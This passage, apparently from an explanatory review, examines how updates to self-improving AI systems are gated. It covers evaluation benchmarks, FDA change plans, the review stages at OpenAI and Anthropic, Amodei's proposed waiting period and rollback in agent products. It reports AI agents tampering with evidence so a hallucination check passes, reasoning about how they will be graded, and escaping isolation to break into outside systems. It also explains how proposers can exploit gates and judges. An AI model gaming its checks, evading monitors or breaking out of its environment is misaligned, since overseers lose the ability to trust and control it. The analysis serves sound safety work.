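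The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The other models scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the same choices 77% of the time. The models tested were among the strongest available when Anthropic published the work in August 2026.

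Two biases explain some of the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A gate could make a similar mistake by favouring the update that best matches the request over the safest one.

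The gap between models and people is less clear than it appears from the headline figures. Before talking to each other, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the study's authors accepted that it is fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers who have talked, although the models had no such discussion. Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The labels record which proposal researchers preferred, which is only loosely related to whether an update is safe.

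Models seem to do better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

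The two benchmarks test different tasks, designing experiments and judging proposals, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they are a reason to let a judge test a proposed training procedure on a small scale before giving a verdict. The gate would still have to establish that results from small runs carry over to the full system.

### Candidates selected to pass

The self-referential candidate in the impossibility proof contains the gate's own code, but a program can exploit a gate without containing it. Researchers saw a simple case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination in coding agents. The agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, and invented the output. The researchers scored each version with a check that relied on special markers in the agent's log of tool use. One version raised its score by removing the markers,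 although its instructions told it not to. This stopped the check from detecting invented tool use but didn't fix the agent's original fault.

The agent could alter the evidence the check depended on. Testing this version on new coding tasks would not have exposed the problem, because the markers would have been missing there too. If the tools had written their own log where no candidate could edit it, this particular trick would not have worked. The researchers could trace what happened because the system keeps a record of each version's changes.

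Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

All of this can happen without a proposer that intends to deceive. If a loop generates many edits and keeps those with the highest scores, it will keep both edits that improve the agent and edits that inflate the score. When real improvements become hard to find, a larger share of the kept edits will be ones that inflate the score. A statistical error budget doesn't prevent this, because it limits how often edits are accepted due to unlucky samples, while an edit that exploits a flaw in the scoring passes every time, however large the sample.

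A capable model may also reason about the gate directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning by a model about how it will be graded or rewarded. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the later GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, though this is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement. Reviewers may catch some of this by reading a candidate's reasoning, but only when the model writes it down.

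### Remedies and their gaps

A held-out check is one that the proposer never sees or optimises for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a safety benchmark can therefore produce real improvements, and held-out checks can help show when it has.

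The audits are especially valuable because they measured behaviour in a different way. If the shop's proposer learned to exploit the judge that reads conversations, having the same judge score new conversations would reveal little. Comparing payment records with the log of identity checks could reveal refunds made without a check, even if the judge missed all of them. But a held-out check can't detect kinds of harm it doesn't measure, and OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

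Requiring someone other than the proposer to approve updates prevents an agent from installing its own work, but it doesn't give the approver better evidence or judgement. In the research on proposals, experienced researchers working alone barely agreed with one another, which is a warning about human approval too. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly confident judgements raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Reading and discussion took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal, so an agent that proposes hundreds of edits a night would overwhelm a panel that worked this way.

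Comparing a candidate with a matched alternative deals with missing evidence and makes the judge's task easier, but it is less clear how well this would withstand a proposer that optimises against it. The search favours alternatives that look very different from the candidate, but a serious harm can leave a small trace, such as one changed digit in an account number. The judge can also be wrong. At the thresholds set in advance for Qwen2.5-32B, DoppelVet accepted 10 of 186 harmful grid-world updates. If a proposer submitted 20 harmful variants, each with that same independent chance of passing, at least one would pass about two times in three. The grid-world loop had no proposer that learned from rejections, so it doesn't measure this risk.

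Abstention is sensible when the evidence can't separate a good update from a bad one. The shop's agent continues as before, and any improvement is delayed. That delay may be serious if the current version has a known fault that the update would repair, in which case someone has to decide by other means. Abstention also doesn't protect against a judge that is confident and wrong, and a successful attempt to game the gate will usually produce a confident approval.

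Rollback limits how long a mistake lasts. Before an update goes live, DoppelVet records the old state and the evidence for its decision, and it restores that state if later monitoring finds a violation. This works only if the monitor can detect violations that the gate missed. In the shop, a monitor that only counted resolved requests would never trigger a rollback for unchecked refunds. Even a good monitor acts after the first violation, when the shop may already have lost the money.

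### A checker used many times

Even a checker that starts out independent of the proposer can lose that independence through repeated use. Suppose the shop reuses the same $n$ test conversations for every update and tells the proposer only whether each candidate passed. Each verdict gives the proposer one bit of information about the test set. Over $k$ decisions, the verdicts could lead the proposer to any of fewer than $2^k$ different candidates. For scores between 0 and 1, we can be 95% confident that none of these candidates scores higher on the test set than its true average by more than

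$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 conversations, this allowance is about 1.4 percentage points for one decision, 6 points for 100 decisions and 19 points for 1,000. These are worst cases, and few proposers would use the verdicts so efficiently. However, if the gate also returns scores or reasons for rejection, each decision reveals more than one bit. Counterexamples that help an honest proposer repair an edit can also show a dishonest one what the gate tests for.

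Fresh conversations make the estimate accurate again, but they don't restore the independence of the judge that scores them. Suppose the proposer submits 1,000 harmful edits, and the judge catches 95% of the 900 that are of one kind and none of the 100 that are of another. It accepts 45 of the first kind and all 100 of the second. The second kind makes up 10% of the harmful edits submitted but 69% of those accepted, even though the proposer has learned nothing. If the proposer then builds on accepted edits, later candidates will contain more of the harm that the judge misses.

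Updating the judge can make this worse. Gong and colleagues point out that revising an evaluator on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. In the example, retraining the judge on accepted edits as examples of good behaviour would teach it that the 100 undetected edits were safe. The shop would need labels from another source, such as fraud investigations or customers' complaints, and would also need labels for a sample of rejected edits.

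A second judge helps only to the extent that it catches harmful edits the first one misses. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful edits and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful edits get past both. If they miss the same edits, 10% still get through. Two copies of one model with different instructions may miss mostly the same edits, and so may two models trained on similar data. Planting known faults and counting how many get past both judges gives an estimate of the overlap.

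The shop could also keep a separate audit whose results the proposer never sees, and use it once a month to decide whether to replace the everyday checker. Even if the proposer eventually learned all twelve decisions in a year, they would reveal at most twelve bits. With 10,000 reserved conversations, the formula gives an allowance of about 2.4 points, provided the conversations still resemble what customers ask and the audit scores them correctly.

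## How developers and regulators gate updates in practice

Medical regulators in the United States have the most developed legal process for gating updates to AI systems. AI companies whose models help build their successors also hold reviews, but they write most of the rules themselves. Makers of self-updating agents may leave the final decision to the user.

### Change plans for medical AI

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review planned changes in advance instead. Congress authorized these plans by law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

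The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. It has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The *modification protocol* fixes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results a candidate must achieve.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, against the device without them.

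Suppose a model looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the retrained model finds at least 92% of the tumours in a reserved test set and raises false alarms on at most 8% of healthy patients. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without another submission. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the current model.

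The ordinary rules apply to changes outside the plan and generally to changes to the plan itself. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. Under a plan, the developer could retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies, but could not release a version marketed as predicting instability in advance, because that would be a new medical claim.

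The baseline is mostly fixed, which limits bio-creep. If another manufacturer later seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, it has to compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a later update.

The manufacturer drafts the criteria, gathers the test data and grades its own candidate updates, and the FDA doesn't review each result before release. But the manufacturer can't lower the standard after seeing a disappointing result without breaking the plan. This protection depends on honest records and on inspectors who read them.

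There is little evidence of how well this works. The FDA publishes a summary when it authorises a device, so researchers can count the plans. But the summary predates every update made under the plan, so it can't show how many candidate updates failed or whether patients fared better afterwards.

The scheme suits narrow models with a known task, so the shop could write a similar plan for its fraud detector. It could hardly do so for an agent that invents its own improvements, because nobody could list those improvements beforehand.

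### Reviews of successor models at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages for a model: research, use by staff, and release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes what each stage involves.

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Models train without internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses in the isolation. The second stage is much riskier because the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before this stage, OpenAI replays past coding sessions to see how the model behaves. It also tests whether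 the model evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor, for example whether it writes down an intention to cheat. For release, OpenAI adds more safety tests and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders.

Some of these checks use absolute limits. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become the first model to reach that level, because of its hacking ability. Such a limit applies whether or not Astra is safer than its predecessor. It triggers stronger safeguards but doesn't by itself require the model to keep any safety property.

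The people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to release it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun to examine models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot's arrangements for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication affect how independent the assessors can be, but being able to report a problem gives an assessor less power than being able to stop a release.

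OpenAI also wants a structured safety argument before it continues any large reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward). Aviation and nuclear power use *safety cases*, detailed arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and offered initial guidelines. A document that falls short of a full safety case may still be useful because it gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

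According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff given limited access to a model built for very long tasks saw it behave in unwanted ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks.

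This is good evidence for a trial period with few users, since the trial found faults that the gate had let through. It is weaker evidence that the repaired gate will catch new faults, because the replayed situations were the ones that had prompted the repairs and OpenAI gave no detection rate.

A review between stages also comes too late if the candidate can do harm while people are still training or testing it. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release escaped its isolation during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its training environment. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. Jobs now stop automatically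 when monitoring detects internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Rules can also become outdated sooner than expected. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

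The law covers released models more fully than internal ones, even though a model can help build its successor without being released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, applies to externally deployed models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set capability levels for AI that speeds up or automates AI research, and extended its safety-case reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models at those levels. This too is the company's own policy, and a commitment to hold reviews isn't evidence of how often they have blocked a model.

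### Claude as author and reviewer

At Anthropic, Claude already does much of the work on its successor. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from the company's research institute, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May that year. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck.

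An automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed code change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it merges. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That makes the inexpensive check worthwhile, though it would have missed the other two-thirds.

Anthropic describes these bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed, so the result is better evidence that Claude can check people's code than that it can check its own. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may overlook the same mistakes it overlooked while writing, as two judges built on one model can share blind spots. False alarms also matter, because engineers tend to ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

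The figures for Claude's success have the same problem. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded. The judge looked for clear success without corrections from the user, so the measure did depend partly on users' behaviour.

The code reviewer checks a change for defects but doesn't test whether a model trained with that code will be as safe as the last one. A bug-free change could still alter the training data and make the next model less honest. The institute warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

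Success in small experiments may not be enough to justify approving an update either. Claude-based agents worked on the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23%. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so approving it based on the small experiment would have meant relying on the wrong evidence.

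METR (2026), an outside organisation, assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It wrote two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated revisions, and asks readers to refer to the first. Readers can compare the two to see where the argument changed. Because METR reviewed a risk report, its work can't replace a check on each new model.

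### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a delay between training a model with "significantly greater capabilities" and using it to improve the next one. He argues that the speed of this loop is itself a danger, because each model could start work on its successor before anyone understood that model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes the delay among five principles for legislation. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

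A delay does not itself test whether a model is safe, so an unsafe model will still be unsafe on the ninetieth day unless someone finds the fault and has the power to act on it. Amodei's other proposals would supply the checks: a risk assessment at the start of training and of internal use, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and government power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The delay would give these people time to work.

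Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to improve future models' capabilities. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the postponement freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company says it will extend the postponement if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore judges its own progress, and the number of issues fixed doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain.

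Critics object that the delay would slow progress much less than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as unaided work and the new one would make it four times as fast. During a 60-day delay, the company does the equivalent of 180 days of unaided work instead of 240, and the new model then makes up the difference in 15 days. The total delay depends on how many generations of models have to wait and how much each one speeds up research compared with the last.

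*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the total using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
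|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two analyses concern different milestones and aren't independent, since both use the same group's model. Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but the length of that delay is a poor measure of a postponement meant to improve security.

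Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume it applies to every incremental improvement. But Amodei's wording would exempt small steps, so a company could avoid the wait by using a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last. This is a known weakness of comparing a candidate with the latest incumbent. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

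Limits based on the purpose of the work are also hard to enforce. Anthropic's commitment still lets a new model do safety research or look for security flaws, and a tool built for those jobs might speed up capability research too. As long as the commitment is voluntary, Anthropic decides which work it allows.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day waiting period wholly inadequate and thinks companies should stop the race towards self-improving AI altogether. Lifland welcomes the waiting period, partly as practice, but wants a longer one and favours limits on the computing power companies devote to AI research. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, which will require an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states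 might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving caps on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such a cap would limit absolute capability, so companies couldn't get past it in small steps, but it would need a measure of intelligence that developers couldn't game.

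A 14-day wait adds very little time. It could be more useful as a trial period if staff used the new model for other work under close monitoring and could extend the wait when they found a fault. OpenAI found its long-task model's failures in this kind of limited use. But two weeks of staff use would probably miss rare failures, which take very large samples to detect.

### Approval and rollback in agent products

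Agents that edit their own harnesses change far more often than frontier models, so their gates have to use fewer resources. MOSS (2026) lets agents built on production frameworks such as OpenClaw rewrite their own source code. According to Cai and colleagues, it tests each change against failures the agent encountered in use, prompts the user to approve the change before deployment, and can roll it back if the updated system fails its health checks.

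The tests cover only those failures, so an edit can pass them and still break something that used to work, as Cai and colleagues warn. A health check may also miss the damage if it confirms only that the agent starts and answers messages.

The remaining check is the user, in this case the shop's manager. The manager could refuse an edit that accepts order numbers as proof of identity, but only if they notice it. A proposer that describes the edit as "faster refunds for returning customers" influences the manager's decision without changing the tests. It would be safer to show the manager conversations in which the current and edited versions act differently.

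Two other systems test changes on more than the original failures. HarnessX (2026) checks for losses on tasks the agent had already solved. Self-Harness (2026) uses one set of tasks for development and holds another back. It accepts a change if the total score rises on at least one set and falls on neither.

The Self-Harness rule is sensible and easy to apply, but an edit can pass it by chance. If an edit has no real effect, and random variation is equally likely to raise or lower the score on each set, independently and with no ties, the edit passes one time in four. An agent that proposed 20 useless edits a night would install about five. Most would be harmless clutter, but edits that do slight damage would pass nearly as often.

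These rules concern task performance, so they protect the identity rule only if the task scores include compliance with it. To find out whether approval and rollback work, an operator would need to record how often users refuse an edit, how often a health check triggers a rollback, and how many harmful edits are found only later. A low refusal rate alone could mean that the edits are good or that users don't read them.

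Rollback can also be incomplete. The shop's agent might store a shortcut in its memory, turn it into a reusable skill and then write new instructions that rely on the skill. Deleting the memory would leave the skill and the instructions in place. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the source of a fault may not remove what the system has already derived from it. They describe MemTX, a method that records where each stored memory came from and what depends on it. With such records, the shop could find the skill and the instructions and withdraw them along with the original memory.
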